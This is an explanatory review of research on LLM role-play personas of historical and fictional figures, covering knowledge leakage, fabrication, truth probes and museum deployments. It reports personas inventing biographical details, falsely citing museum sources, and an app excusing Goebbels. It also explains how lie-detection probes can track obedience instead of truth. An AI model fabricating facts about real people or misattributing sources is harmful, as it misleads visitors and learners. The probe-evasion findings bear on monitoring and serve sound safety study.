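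GPT-5.5 recognised the boundary on 643 of the 732 questions about people and characters, but answered all 643 anyway. Yet it almost never claimed to own a smartphone. Han and colleagues suggest that facts about particular people are harder to suppress than general modern concepts. A simpler explanation is that GPT-5.5 gives a true answer when one is offered and otherwise declines. If so, a museum persona running on it would break character more often than it misled visitors. It still picked a false option in 124 of the 643 cases, or about 17% of all 732 questions, compared with under 3% for Gemini.

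To test whether the models had guessed, Han and colleagues repeated the questions for which each model had picked the true answer, with the model now playing Beth Harmon herself. Gemini was right in all 388 of its cases, GPT-5.5 in 510 of 519 and GPT-4o in 47 of 60. With no role, the three models were right between 93% and 99.5% of the time, so lucky guessing explains few of the true answers.

The check is weaker evidence of why the model gave those answers. Han and colleagues describe a failure to suppress knowledge, which implies that the model was trying to suppress it, but a model that treated a multiple-choice question as a quiz would produce the same results. The check also leaves out the false answers, so nobody knows whether GPT-5.5 would have got those 124 questions right without a role.

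When GPT-4o answered the awareness question and then the compliance question in one conversation, it declined 80.6% of the questions about people and characters, up from 10.4% when the two tests were run separately. For example, after saying that he doesn't know Beth Harmon, Shakespeare rarely goes on to discuss her chess lessons. Han and colleagues don't credit this to better role-play, since the model may only be staying consistent with its last reply. A visitor might not care about the reason, but visitors seldom begin by asking whether Shakespeare has heard of someone, so a developer would have to put that question to the model behind the scenes.

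The share of questions on which a model recognised the boundary and answered anyway also differed by region. Averaged over the six models, it was 56.0% for Spanish characters, 48.6% for English-speaking ones, 45.7% for Chinese, 37.9% for Indonesian and 36.5% for Korean. Han and colleagues think models may be less able to withhold knowledge about well-documented characters. GPT-4o's results fit that explanation, with 90.4% for Spain and 49.6% for Korea, but GPT-5.5's do not, because its lowest figure, 38.9%, was for the English-speaking characters, who are surely the best documented in its training text. The averages are weak evidence about culture because there were only eight characters per region and results varied so widely between models.

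### A character at one moment in a story

The date of death is a crude limit on what a persona should know. A museum might want a persona of Darwin as he was aboard the *Beagle*, more than twenty years before *On the Origin of Species*, and that persona should not explain natural selection.

*TIMECHARA* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem in fiction. It uses 14 characters from the *Harry Potter*, *Lord of the Rings*, *Twilight* and *Hunger Games* novels, each fixed at a particular moment, and contains 10,895 interview questions that models answer in their own words. A model playing Harry Potter in his first year at school should not know whom he will marry. At Christmas that year, Hermione should know she wasn't there when Harry received his invisibility cloak, while Ron should remember seeing it. Some questions contain a false premise, such as asking how Harry joined Slytherin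 when he joined Gryffindor.

On a sample of 600 questions, GPT-4o's answers were consistent with the character's position in the story this often:

| Type of question | Ordinary prompt | With the remedy | With the remedy and limited retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events in the character's future | 46.0% | 94.5% | 95.5% |
| Past events the character did not witness | 74.0% | 84.0% | 89.0% |
| Past events the character witnessed | 90.0% | 83.0% | 86.0% |
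| Other facts about the past, half with a false premise | 65.5% | 68.5% | 79.5% |
| All questions | 64.5% | 82.2% | 87.5% |

GPT-4o failed more than half of the questions about the future with the ordinary prompt, even though that prompt told it not to mention later events. Most of these failures were presumably true statements about the novels that described events which had not yet happened at that point in the story.

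The remedy, called Narrative-Experts, has the model work out what the character could know before it replies in character. The model first identifies the book and chapter that the question refers to. If the event is in the character's future, the system adds a warning not to answer. If the event is in the past, the model decides whether the character was present, and the system adds a different warning if not. The last column gives results when the system also retrieves passages from the novels, limited to events before the chosen moment. This limit matters because unrestricted retrieval lowered GPT-4 Turbo's score on questions about the future from 46.5% to 33.5%.

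With this remedy, GPT-4o lost seven points on events that the character had witnessed, because it sometimes misplaced them. The remedy also depends on the model's ability to place events, and Mistral 7B, a small open model, improved only from 44.5% to 55.0% on questions about the future. All of these models are now old and their scores are mainly of historical interest, but a stricter boundary can still take away things the character ought to know. Bai and colleagues' stricter prompt had a similar side effect.

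People change their minds as well as learning things. *ARCANE* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2026) puts the same situation to a character at several points in a narrative and scores whether each response fits that stage. For example, when a former bully asks for help, the early Harry should refuse and the late Harry should accept. The benchmark has 4,854 such items for 87 characters from 19 novels and other narratives. Benjamin Franklin's *Autobiography* is one of the five books in the main evaluation.

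Song and colleagues gave six models different kinds of background on a character. A summary of how the character had developed up to the chapter in question worked best for every model, beating the best alternative by 2.2 to 8.4 points out of 100. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the summary beat retrieved passages by only half a point on scenes taken from the book, but its advantage was 7.7 points on situations far outside the book.

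This bears on historical personas because visitors often ask what Franklin would have thought of something he never encountered. But *ARCANE* scores how well a response fits the book, not whether it is true. A language model derived the correct responses from the book, human annotators checked them only in part, and Franklin's account of himself may not be accurate. *Chronologic* (2026) asks for answers from a typical writer of a period rather than a named person.

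### Declining without going silent

If a benchmark includes questions that the character should answer, it can reveal when a model declines everything. *Staying In Character* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has 4,386 multiple-choice questions about eight novels, 2,442 within the character's knowledge and 1,944 beyond it. For example, a model playing Inspector Lestrade should not confirm a deduction that Sherlock Holmes made while Lestrade was elsewhere.

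A model that could search the whole novel correctly answered 63.8% of the questions within the character's knowledge, but declined only 10.0% of those beyond it. Tang and colleagues' system tags every fact with the characters who could know it and searches only the facts tagged for the character it is playing. It answered 68.1% correctly and declined 81.2%. When they removed its store of facts, it declined 93.1% of the questions beyond the character's knowledge but answered just 10.8% of those within it. A benchmark that counted only refusals would have ranked this version first, even though it answered so few of the questions it should have.

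Newer models may already be better at keeping to what a character knows, at least when someone states the limits explicitly. Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, wrote scenes in which the prompt contains a fact hidden from the character. In one, a character who speaks no Spanish overhears two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is in the warehouse, and a companion then asks what they said. Each scene has a second version with a different hidden fact. To correct for lucky guesses, Zhang subtracts mentions of the other version's fact from mentions of the fact in the prompt.

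Eleven open models, none with more than 40 billion parameters, revealed what was said in a language the character didn't know at a rate 67 points above guessing, and what was said out of earshot at 72 points above, even though most of them could state correctly what the character had understood or heard. This is the same gap that *CHARM* found, but in free conversation. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and xAI's Grok 4.7 stayed at or below 1 point, and Claude Opus 5.5 stayed at or below 5.4. These models still passed on about 99% of what the character was allowed to know, so they weren't just refusing. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored worse, at 26 points for the unknown language, but more reasoning effort reduced that to 3.

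Models that did well in one prompt format did not always do well in another. Gemma 4 31B never revealed unheard speech in one version of the test, but its leak rose to 62 points when Zhang changed only the layout of the scene description. *CHARM* used one format for each type of question, so its percentages could be quite different under another prompt.

The most reliable fix in these scenes was to leave the hidden fact out of the prompt, which reduced the leak to zero. A museum could likewise leave facts out of the documents it gives a persona, but not out of what the model learned in pretraining, which is where the Shakespeare persona's knowledge of Beth Harmon comes from. The nearest equivalent there is to have the model establish what the character knows before it answers. Asking the models to list what the character could perceive cut the leak by about 65% on average, but some models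 put the hidden fact on the list.

### Wrong facts within the character's own knowledge

The opposite failure, in which a persona misses a mistake about its own life, is more serious for someone who wants to learn about a real person. Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *Revealing and Mitigating the Challenge of Detecting Character Knowledge Errors*. They drew 495 true memories from Wikipedia for nine well-known real and fictional characters and turned each memory into two questions. One contained a small error that the character should correct, and the other contained something beyond the character's knowledge, which the character should meet with confusion or refusal.

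One question for a model playing Beethoven is whether he remembers his dear friend Karl Amenda, who supposedly taught him the violin and viola. Amenda was a friend, but Beethoven learned both instruments from a relative, Franz Rovantini. Llama 3 8B called Amenda "a most excellent and patient instructor" and credited him with shaping Beethoven's early musical efforts. The model fabricated this part of Beethoven's life, though staying in character did not require it.

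| Model | Caught errors within the character's knowledge | Caught errors beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.2% | 52.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 32.7% | 65.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 27.0% | 58.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.8% | 25.3% |

Errors about events were harder to catch than errors about identity. GPT-4o caught 39.3% of the event errors and 58.9% of the identity errors. The column on the right is less useful for judging truthfulness. One question to the Martin Luther King Jr. persona is whether he is the son of Guido van Rossum, the creator of the Python programming language. Llama 3 8B correctly replied that he was not and named his real father, but Zhang and colleagues treat the reply as a failure because the persona showed no surprise at the mention of Python.

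The proposed remedy has the model recall related memories, check them against Wikipedia and then criticise the question before answering. It raised GPT-3.5's score for catching errors within the character's knowledge from 23.8% to 74.1%, and Llama 3 8B's from 27.0% to 64.9%. Giving GPT-3.5 only the Wikipedia passages raised its score to 47.1%, so much of the gain came from how the model used them.

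The experiment has no neutral baseline, so we can't conclude from these numbers that the persona caused the errors. An ordinary assistant might also accept that Amenda taught Beethoven if a user says so confidently. The questions are also designed to mislead, which most people talking to a Beethoven persona aren't trying to do.

*FURINA* tested more ordinary conversation, with characters chatting in groups, and found far fewer errors. For established characters in English, it reports factual errors in 2.0% of GPT-4o's replies, 1.9% of o3's and 3.7% of Claude 4 Sonnet's. The rate for Qwen3 32B was 6.7%, and it rose to 13.7% when the model reasoned before replying. Reasoning barely changed Claude's rate.

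GPT-4o thus missed more than half of the false premises about a character's life but made factual errors in only one reply in fifty. The difference is partly real, since a short remark in a group chat contains few claims that could be wrong. But the *FURINA* rates are probably also too low. A judge model compared each reply with another model's, and a checker then searched the judge's comments for signs of a hallucination. An error counted only if it came up both times the judge made the comparison, so the rates leave out any mistake the judge overlooked.

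*CharacterBench* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2024) used human markers instead, and scored factual accuracy about the character separately from keeping within the character's knowledge. For the accuracy questions, it used only celebrities and gave the model a brief profile, but not the detailed one the questions came from. The model therefore had to recall the person's life, as a museum persona does when it has no documents to consult. Asking the same model the same questions without the persona would help supply the comparison that is still missing.

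### From novels to real lives

These tests are easier to build for fictional characters, because a novel shows who was present at an event and a grader can look up the answer. Ahn and colleagues found that their judge model agreed with human markers much more often when it had a note of what the character knew at the time. Nobody can write such notes as confidently for a real person. Gregor Mendel published his experiments on heredity in 1866, sixteen years before Darwin died, but there is no good evidence that Darwin read them. A test that used Darwin's death as the cutoff would include Mendel's work in what Darwin knew, although a historian probably would not.

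Findings about fictional characters are most likely to apply to historical ones when the model has to withhold something it knows. Withholding Harry's marriage seems to require much the same restraint as withholding Darwin's later books. *CHARM* includes both real and fictional characters, so it could have tested this directly, but Han and colleagues report results by region and type of question, not separately for the two kinds of character.

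A model that invents a breakfast for Marie Curie has fabricated part of a real person's life, whereas a breakfast the novel never mentions only extends Harry's story. A benchmark with an answer key drawn from a novel is of little use for measuring fabrications about real people, and multiple-choice questions can't detect them at all.

The choice of characters limits the results further. *CHARM* required each character to have a Wikipedia article at least 5,000 characters long, and *TIMECHARA* took its characters from some of the best-selling novels of all time. *CHARM* also has some odd entries, such as Rocky Balboa, the boxer from a film series that began in 1976, who is classed as a character from before 1900. Some of his expected refusals are therefore hard to defend.

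Small museums often want a persona of someone much less famous, such as the founder of a local mill. Models get rare facts wrong most often, so a good score on a test like *CHARM* would not show how accurate such a persona is when it tells visitors about the mill.

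## What measurements inside the model show

Benchmarks score what a persona says, so they can't show whether a false answer comes from missing knowledge or from role-play. When a model speaking as Darwin agrees that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves, it may have lost access to the fact that light needs no medium, or it may still have that fact and be answering as a Victorian would.

A visitor hears the same falsehood whether the model has lost the correct fact or still represents it while playing the persona, but a developer has more options if the model still represents it. The model should then concede when a visitor pushes back, and software that monitors its activations might detect the false claim. Neither pushback nor monitoring will help if the model has lost the fact.

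Sturgeon and colleagues use a working definition of belief for language models, without claiming that models literally believe things. Under this definition, a model holds a claim to the extent that it represents the claim internally as true, stands by it when someone objects, and reasons from it later.

### How a truth probe works

Sturgeon and colleagues used a truth probe, a simple classifier that estimates from a model's activations whether the model represents a statement as true. They began with 800 true and 800 false statements from a public collection by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, which includes simple claims about which country a city is in. They ran each statement through the model and recorded the activations at its last word in one of the model's layers (the successive stages of its processing).

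They then fitted a linear classifier to these recordings. The classifier multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results to get a score, with weights chosen to give true statements high scores and false ones low scores. The same weights can score any new statement, such as the one about the aether.

These raw scores have no natural unit, so the last step is to rescale them:

scaled score = (raw score − average for false statements) / (average for true statements − average for false statements)

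The average false statement now scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. If false statements averaged −3 and true ones +2, a statement with a raw score of −1 would get 0.4.

The classifier may not have found truth, because it will use any difference that separates the 1,600 statements into true and false. If the true ones also sound more familiar, it may learn familiarity instead. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probe may track how likely or coherent a statement is.

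### Period beliefs after training

The experiment's personas were ten real people, including Herodotus, Ibn al-Haytham, Machiavelli, Ada Lovelace, Curie and Richard Nixon, and five typical characters, including a Victorian spiritualist. For each persona, a language model wrote 120 period beliefs and 120 control falsehoods, which are false claims on similar topics that the persona would have rejected. All 240 are false today, so a difference between the two sets should reflect the persona.

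Sturgeon and colleagues also tested whether the models would stand by a period belief. They inserted the belief into the conversation as if the model had just said it in character, then replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In a separate test, they asked a follow-up question whose answer depended on the belief. These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B:

| Measure | Ordinary fine-tuning | Character training |
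|---|---|---|
| Movement of period beliefs towards "true" | +0.05 | +0.124 |
| Stood by a period belief when challenged | 14.2% | 62.3% |
| Stood by a control falsehood when challenged | 0.5% | 13.5% |
| Reasoned from the period belief afterwards | 34.5% | 70.1% |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the model sounded like Darwin but usually gave up Darwin's mistakes as soon as someone questioned them, often without leaving the role. When challenged on true claims that people of the period accepted, it stood by them 64.9% of the time, so it wasn't just agreeing with every objection.

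A model that gives up a belief under pressure may still have held it. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) compared beliefs that models represented equally strongly. In 83.3% of the combinations of model and subject they tested, the beliefs with less support from the model's other beliefs changed more when challenged. A belief in the aether would have little support from a model's other beliefs about physics, which are mostly modern, so the model might drop it easily even if it had held it.

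Fine-tuning raised the average score of period beliefs by 0.05 to 0.43, compared with 0.86 for true claims accepted in the period. Period beliefs must therefore have scored about 0.38 before any persona, well above the average false statement. That makes sense for claims that educated people once defended in print, but it means the probe did not firmly classify beliefs such as the aether as false even before fine-tuning.

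The fine-tuning examples may partly explain why so little changed. All fifteen personas answered the same 300 questions, such as "What is a smell that takes you back somewhere?", which gave the Darwin persona little reason to mention the aether. Character training, by contrast, starts from a written description of both the person's worldview and their voice. Some of the difference between the two methods may therefore come from the topics of the examples.

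The +0.124 for character training is the movement of period beliefs minus the movement of control falsehoods, so it isn't quite comparable with the +0.05. In a later layer, the same difference was +0.201 for character training and close to zero for ordinary fine-tuning.

The size of the shift also depends heavily on the probe. Character training changed how the model encodes truth, so Sturgeon and colleagues fitted a new probe to each trained model. The original probe gave a shift of only +0.04, but this rose to +0.39 when they kept its weights and recomputed the 0 and 1 points for the trained model. All these figures are positive, so I trust the direction of the shift much more than its size. The smaller Qwen 3 8B showed the same pattern more weakly, with a shift of +0.089 and a defence rate of 41.6%.

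Character training also made Llama deny modern truths 37.5 points more often than the original model did. For a visitor, a persona that denies germ theory is worse than one that doesn't know about it. But the denials alone can't show whether the model had begun to represent these truths as false or was just playing the role more consistently. The refitted probe gave lower scores to truths that the person's era rejected, while the original probe did not.

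For comparison, Sturgeon and colleagues measured emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, makes it broadly malicious. They found that claims denying or excusing historical atrocities moved 0.28 towards "true".

### A large "protection gap" with little change of belief

Sturgeon and colleagues also report a much larger number, the "protection gap", which is the change in the probe's score for period beliefs minus the change for control falsehoods, in raw units instead of on the 0-to-1 scale. For Llama it was +0.86 with a system prompt, +0.93 after ordinary fine-tuning and +0.56 after character training. These figures do not by themselves show that the personas had come to represent the aether as real.

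The separate changes explain why that would be a mistake. These are from an earlier layer of the same model:

| Type of statement | Change with a system prompt | Change after ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Simple facts true in every era | −2.38 | −2.55 |
| Control falsehoods | −1.88 | −1.67 |
| Period beliefs | −0.91 | −0.07 |

After fine-tuning, no category moved towards "true". The score for period beliefs barely changed, while the score for control falsehoods fell by 1.67, leaving a gap of 1.60. The persona "protects" period beliefs only in that their scores fall less than those of the other categories.

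The table's scores come from layer 30, where the probe probably works badly. Scores fell most for simple facts, which a Darwin persona is unlikely to doubt. Sturgeon and colleagues fitted the probe to plain text, and when they tested it on true and false statements in chat format, it ranked them no better than chance in Llama's layers 24 to 30. In layer 56, the source of the three gaps above, it ranked a true statement above a false one 92% of the time.

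The gap was smaller after character training than with a system prompt, although character training changed the model's behaviour far more, so the gap doesn't measure how deeply a model has adopted a belief. In Llama, much of the gap remained even when the facts used to set the role were about the wrong person. The gap was +0.88 with 32 facts about the persona's life and +0.67 with 32 facts taken from the other personas. In Qwen, only the matching facts produced a positive gap.

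The gap does suggest that the model keeps track of what the person would have accepted. Sturgeon and colleagues fitted another classifier to tell period beliefs from control falsehoods, and it was right 95.2% of the time. Its weights were almost unrelated in direction to those of the truth probe (a cosine similarity of −0.003, where 1 would mean the same direction). Llama therefore seems to represent whether Darwin would agree with a claim separately from whether the claim is true, as a model would need to do to express a belief in character without holding it.

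### Probes that follow obedience instead of truth

All of this depends on whether truth probes still work when a model is in character. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, September 2026) tested this directly, using falsehoods that models produced themselves in role, whereas Sturgeon and colleagues had scored ready-made statements placed in the user's turn.

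Von Klinski and colleagues used fifteen personas whose beliefs contradict the facts. Five were historical types: a Ptolemaic astronomer, a medieval physician, a phrenologist, a chemist who believed in phlogiston, and a Victorian who blamed cholera on foul air. The others included a flat-earther and a wizard from *Harry Potter*. Llama 3.3 70B and two Gemma models answered yes/no questions as each persona and as a helpful assistant. For example, the astronomer had to say whether the Earth travels around the Sun once each year. The researchers kept the 1,486 questions that all three models answered correctly as the assistant and falsely as the persona, which gave them 8,916 answers.

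In this design, every false answer follows a persona prompt and every true answer follows the assistant prompt, so a probe could score well just by detecting which prompt was used. The researchers therefore also placed the true and false answers after the persona prompt, as if the astronomer had given both.

The researchers built further tests in which the true answer has some other disadvantage, to find out what else the probes might be following. In the compliance test, the model must give the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets. The answer "(13)" is correct but breaks the format, while "[11]" is wrong but follows it. In the likelihood test, a long game that rewards wrong answers makes the wrong answer the more likely reply.

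The score is the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true answer above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a score near 0 means that the probe has the order backwards. These are the results for six of the probes on Llama:

| What the probe learned from | Separate prompts | Shared persona prompt | Likelihood test | Compliance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain factual statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.070 |
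| The same kind of statements in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.170 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.141 |
| Pairs of truthful and dishonest replies | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 0.032 |
| Factual statements plus forced wrong answers | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The first five probes all scored a wrong answer that obeyed the prompt above a right answer that disobeyed it. This is a serious problem for studying personas, because a false answer from the astronomer also obeys the prompt. A probe that tracks obedience would score that answer as true, and a researcher could easily mistake the score for a change in the model's beliefs.

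The last probe is von Klinski and colleagues' own. To its training data they added questions such as whether oxygen has the symbol O, with an instruction to always answer "No". They included both replies and labelled "Yes" as true, so the probe could no longer succeed by scoring obedient replies as true. Its perfect scores on the two added tests are unsurprising because they designed the training for those tests. Its score of 0.976 is more impressive because the training data contained no personas.

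Under the shared persona prompt, this probe scored between 0.983 and 0.998 for each of the five historical types on Llama. Its lowest scores, about 0.89, were for the wizard and a citizen of *Star Trek*'s Federation. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that models were trained on so much text about these fictional worlds that they mix facts about them with facts about the real world. The average score over all fifteen personas was lower on Gemma 3 27B, at 0.900, and higher on Gemma 4 31B, at 0.988.

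Other confounders probably remain. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was almost perfect on all the added tests but scored 0.171 under the shared persona prompt, so its output must have depended on something those tests did not cover.

### How far to trust the findings on belief

Sturgeon and colleagues used a probe much like the one in the first row, which did barely better than guessing under a persona prompt. That makes me less confident in their exact numbers, but it weakens their main conclusion less than it might seem.

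The low score may partly reflect the layer and the position in the text that von Klinski and colleagues chose. They took their version of the simple probe from layer 18 of Llama, while Sturgeon and colleagues relied mainly on layer 56, where their probe passed its check in chat format. When von Klinski and colleagues fitted the same probe to the marker at the end of a reply instead of the last word, its score under the persona prompt rose from 0.607 to 0.898. But nobody appears to have run the compliance test on layer 56, so obedience could still have affected the original results.

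If it did, period beliefs should have looked truer than they were, since the Darwin prompt calls for affirming the aether. That can't explain a movement of only +0.05. The probe did pick up larger shifts after character training and emergent misalignment, so the small movement is probably not due to the probe barely registering truth.

Obedience is a bigger worry for the protection gap and for character training, where the claim is that something inside the model shifted. Sturgeon and colleagues partly addressed this by removing from the activations the direction that separates period beliefs from control falsehoods, and 61% of Llama's shift after character training remained. The statements were also in the user's turn, so the model was not obeying anything by reading them. The drawback, as von Klinski and colleagues point out, is that the model might never have made those statements itself.

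For personas set by a system prompt, the 0.976 result is better evidence than anything in the earlier experiment. A model playing a Ptolemaic astronomer still carries a readable signal that the Earth orbits the Sun. But nobody appears to have tried the better probe on fine-tuned or character-trained personas. For ordinary fine-tuning, the best evidence is how readily the models dropped their false claims. For character training, I think some change of belief is likely, but its size is unknown.

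A readable signal also doesn't prove that the model uses it when it answers. In the fine-tuned personas, Sturgeon and colleagues found a modest link between a period belief's probe score and how often the model defended that belief. The model defended beliefs that scored one standard deviation below average about 7% of the time, compared with 27% for beliefs that scored one standard deviation above.

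### Longer conversations

Von Klinski and colleagues tested one question at a time, but a visitor may talk to a persona for ten minutes. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B scripted conversations as though it had taken part in them. In one script, the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god.

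They had fitted their probe partly to examples in which a user declares "opposite day" and the model deliberately gives wrong answers, much like the forced wrong answers in von Klinski and colleagues' training. On questions about chakras, the probe nevertheless scored false answers as more factual than true ones, and the model's accuracy fell from 77.8% to 0%. On general science, the probe stayed roughly stable and accuracy fell only from 99% to 95%.

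In another script, two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, and the probe's scores flipped back and forth depending on which side the model was playing. Lampinen and colleagues take this as a sign of role-play rather than a lasting change in what the model knows. That seems right, since a model that had lost a fact would not recover it whenever it argued the other side. Science fiction stories presented as the model's own writing changed the scores much less, so playing a part seems to matter more than the subject.

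A long talk with a Darwin persona about the nature of light might have the same effect on claims about the aether but not on claims about the boiling point of water. The model could still be playing a role, but a museum that used a probe to catch false claims might find that the probe failed on the topic under discussion. The same caution applies to the shift in internal dates that Bai and colleagues reported, since that finding also relies on linear probes.

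### When the model has no fact to preserve

The studies by Sturgeon and colleagues and by von Klinski and colleagues tested beliefs about the world, and in each case the model had a true answer that the persona could hide. A model that affirms the aether in role was trained on modern physics, and von Klinski and colleagues kept only questions that the models could answer correctly as assistants. But the model may contain no true answer about what Marie Curie ate for breakfast on the day of her first Nobel Prize, so when a Curie persona describes that breakfast, it makes little sense to ask whether the fact is lost or hidden.

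Sturgeon and colleagues' training examples show how easily false biographical details can get into the data. Asked about smells, a language model answering as Darwin recalled the damp vegetation of Brazil, which he first saw on the *Beagle* voyage, and added, "I was then a young man of two-and-twenty". Darwin was in fact 23, having had his birthday sixteen days before the ship reached Brazil. The persona learned from claims like this one, but none of the probes or challenges tested them.

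An ordinary truth probe would be poorly suited to this because its only categories are true and false. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) tested sixteen models on statements about things that don't exist, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." Two-way probes often confidently labelled these statements true or false. A probe with a third category for "neither" did better, though the models were small and the statements short. If a two-way probe labelled the story about Curie's breakfast as true, that might mean only that the story sounds plausible.

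It may be more useful to look for signs that the model doesn't know the answer. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) reports that a chat model could make things up when its signal for familiar names, the kind Anthropic described in Claude, was artificially strengthened.

In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) came closer to the problem of missing records. They used 60 questions that a large model can answer and 60 about private, unrecorded details of real places, which nobody can answer. After every question they inserted the same reply, that the model did not know the answer, and then compared the average activations for the two sets. The difference between the averages helped to tell false claims of ignorance from honest ones on two of four models, and narrowly on a third.

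Nobody appears to have tested this on a persona. A researcher could ask a Curie persona about her prizes and about what she ate for breakfast, then check whether the activations during the breakfast answers resemble those for the unanswerable questions. If they did, a developer could use that signal to make the persona decline such questions instead of inventing answers.

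## What happened in museums, classrooms and chat apps

Case reports from museums, classrooms and chat apps cover what people ask a persona and how its mistakes look to them, which laboratory tests mostly leave out. A single transcript can show that a failure occurs but not how often, because people tend to write up the replies that struck them. To show that the persona caused the failure, someone would also have to ask the same model the same question with no persona, and no published report on a deployed persona appears to include that comparison.

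### Hedy Lamarr in 1951

In the summer of 2024, a doctoral researcher who had worked in German history museums built a chatbot of Hedy Lamarr, the Austrian-American film star who co-invented a frequency-hopping technique for radio signals. It ran for 25 days at an exhibition in Bergen, Norway. The conversation was set in a Hollywood café in 1951, shortly before a press conference, and visitors typed in English or German. The chatbot used GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, and had no access to an archive. Its 64 prompt instructions covered Lamarr's life, her inventions and some of her own words. They also called for short replies and no knowledge of anything after 1951.

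When a user admitted to not knowing Lamarr's work, the chatbot said that she had become famous in the 1940s with films like *Ecstasy* and *Samson and Delilah*. *Ecstasy* dates from 1933, a recorded fact that the model got wrong even though its prompt gave the correct year. One plausible cause is that the model, in keeping its reply short, grouped her most notorious European film with her Hollywood fame, which does belong to the 1940s. A curator who checked this persona by reading its prompt would have missed the error.

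The chatbot also left things out. Its instructions were to mention that Lamarr's parents opposed her first marriage, to the arms manufacturer Friedrich Mandl, because of his ties to Mussolini and Hitler. In conversation it reduced this to "a difficult marriage". It did not bring up antisemitism, Nazism or Lamarr's Jewish ancestry unless a user asked very precisely, and even then it tended towards platitudes. When asked about her heritage, the chatbot called it "one of culture and resilience".

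None of that is false, and it may be in character, since a film star about to face the press in 1951 might have kept quiet about some of these things. But a visitor who knew nothing about Lamarr would have left without learning why she fled Austria. Visitors still liked the chatbot, especially those who had rarely used chatbots.

The builder tried to fix the tone by supplying real quotations and banning words such as "delve" and "tapestry", but the model followed only some of these rules. The biographical sources included Lamarr's ghostwritten autobiography, which she disavowed, so a persona could follow its sources closely and still say things she denied.

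GPT-4o mini is an old model, and a current one would probably date *Ecstasy* correctly. GPT-4o mini might also have made the same mistake when summarizing Lamarr's career without a persona.

### Striking workers in Copenhagen

A pilot at the Workers' Museum in Copenhagen provides one of the few counts. Most visitors walked past the museum's group of mannequins dressed as nineteenth-century strikers. Engstrøm and Løvlie (2025), in *Using a Large Language Model as Design Material*, used ChatGPT to give the strikers voices. They created three typical workers and gave each the same background material, published by the museum.

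The personas differed only in how they should handle a question the material did not answer. Lars had to say he knew nothing about it and ask for a different question. Jørgen had to steer the conversation towards something the material covered, and Erik had no instructions for such questions.

Ten people talked to the mannequins while a researcher typed their questions into ChatGPT and played the replies aloud. Eight were aged 12 to 28, and the other two worked in the museum's education team. The personas received 108 questions. Engstrøm and Løvlie found no factually incorrect information in the replies, but they found ten departures from the instructions. In several sessions, a persona said that its information came from the museum's material when the material did not contain it.

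Finding no errors in 108 replies is encouraging, but a sample this small can't rule out a true error rate of up to almost 3%. The category "factually incorrect" also doesn't cover every fabrication. For example, a persona could give true information but falsely credit it to the museum. That may do more harm than a wrong date, because visitors have good reason to trust the museum.

Most of the testers preferred Erik, whose answers were livelier. Lars couldn't say what his favourite food was or whether he had any pets. Before the test, the two museum employees had stressed the risk of disinformation, but they soon grew frustrated with Lars and also much preferred Erik. There were only ten testers, recruited through the researchers' own networks, so their preferences can't establish what visitors in general want. The employees' reaction still matters because people in their position decide how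 strict a museum's persona will be.

Engstrøm and Løvlie also describe a major European art museum that used retrieval to keep its artist persona accurate. The persona could answer only a small range of questions, and an influential critic called the conversations "profoundly meaningless".

For a second round with three 14-year-old girls, the researchers created two more worker personas. Jens drew on factual articles about the period, while Mads drew on a historical novel and answered as its main character. When one girl asked about their childhoods, Jens described poverty and cramped apartments in general terms. Mads said that his mother had died when he was little and that he had worked on Swedish farms with his father, Lasse. The girl preferred Mads because he seemed more "human".

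Overall, though, the girls could not clearly tell how the two differed, apparently because Jens also sometimes made up personal details, including children and a family life. The researchers counted five departures from instructions in 38 questions.

The display presents the strikers as a group, yet testers kept asking them as individuals about their opinions, feelings and daily lives. Historical records rarely answer such questions. A typical worker who never existed has no biography for a made-up favourite dish to contradict, which may help explain why the researchers found no errors. The Copenhagen result is therefore weak evidence of how a Marie Curie persona would do.

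Engstrøm and Løvlie suggest that museums could welcome personal questions and make clear that the answers are partly fiction. Some of their students did this for the National Museum of Denmark with a Viking sorceress who tells visitors' fortunes. Few people would mistake a fortune for historical fact, but they could more easily believe a worker's story about his childhood.

### Goebbels, Harriet Tubman and Anne Frank

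The best-known early case is Historical Figures, an app built on ChatGPT that went viral in January 2023. It let users talk to more than 20,000 people from the past, including Hitler, and Jewish organisations criticised it for spreading hate and misinformation, according to OECD's *AI Chatbot Sparks Outrage for Simulating Conversations with Hitler* (2023). Popular Science's *‘Historical’ AI chatbots aren’t just inaccurate—they are dangerous* reports that the app ranked 76th among educational apps in Apple's store and was advertised as suitable for anyone over nine. Its developer, Sidhant Chaddha, admitted that ChatGPT's confidence and inaccuracy made a "dangerous combination" for users who assumed its claims had sources.

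*AI and the Holocaust*, a report for UNESCO (Makhortykh, 2024), describes the worst of the app's errors. The app claimed that Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister, had not been intentionally involved in the Holocaust and had tried to prevent violence against Jews. The claim is historically false, and it is also out of character for Goebbels, who spent years publicly promoting hatred of Jews.

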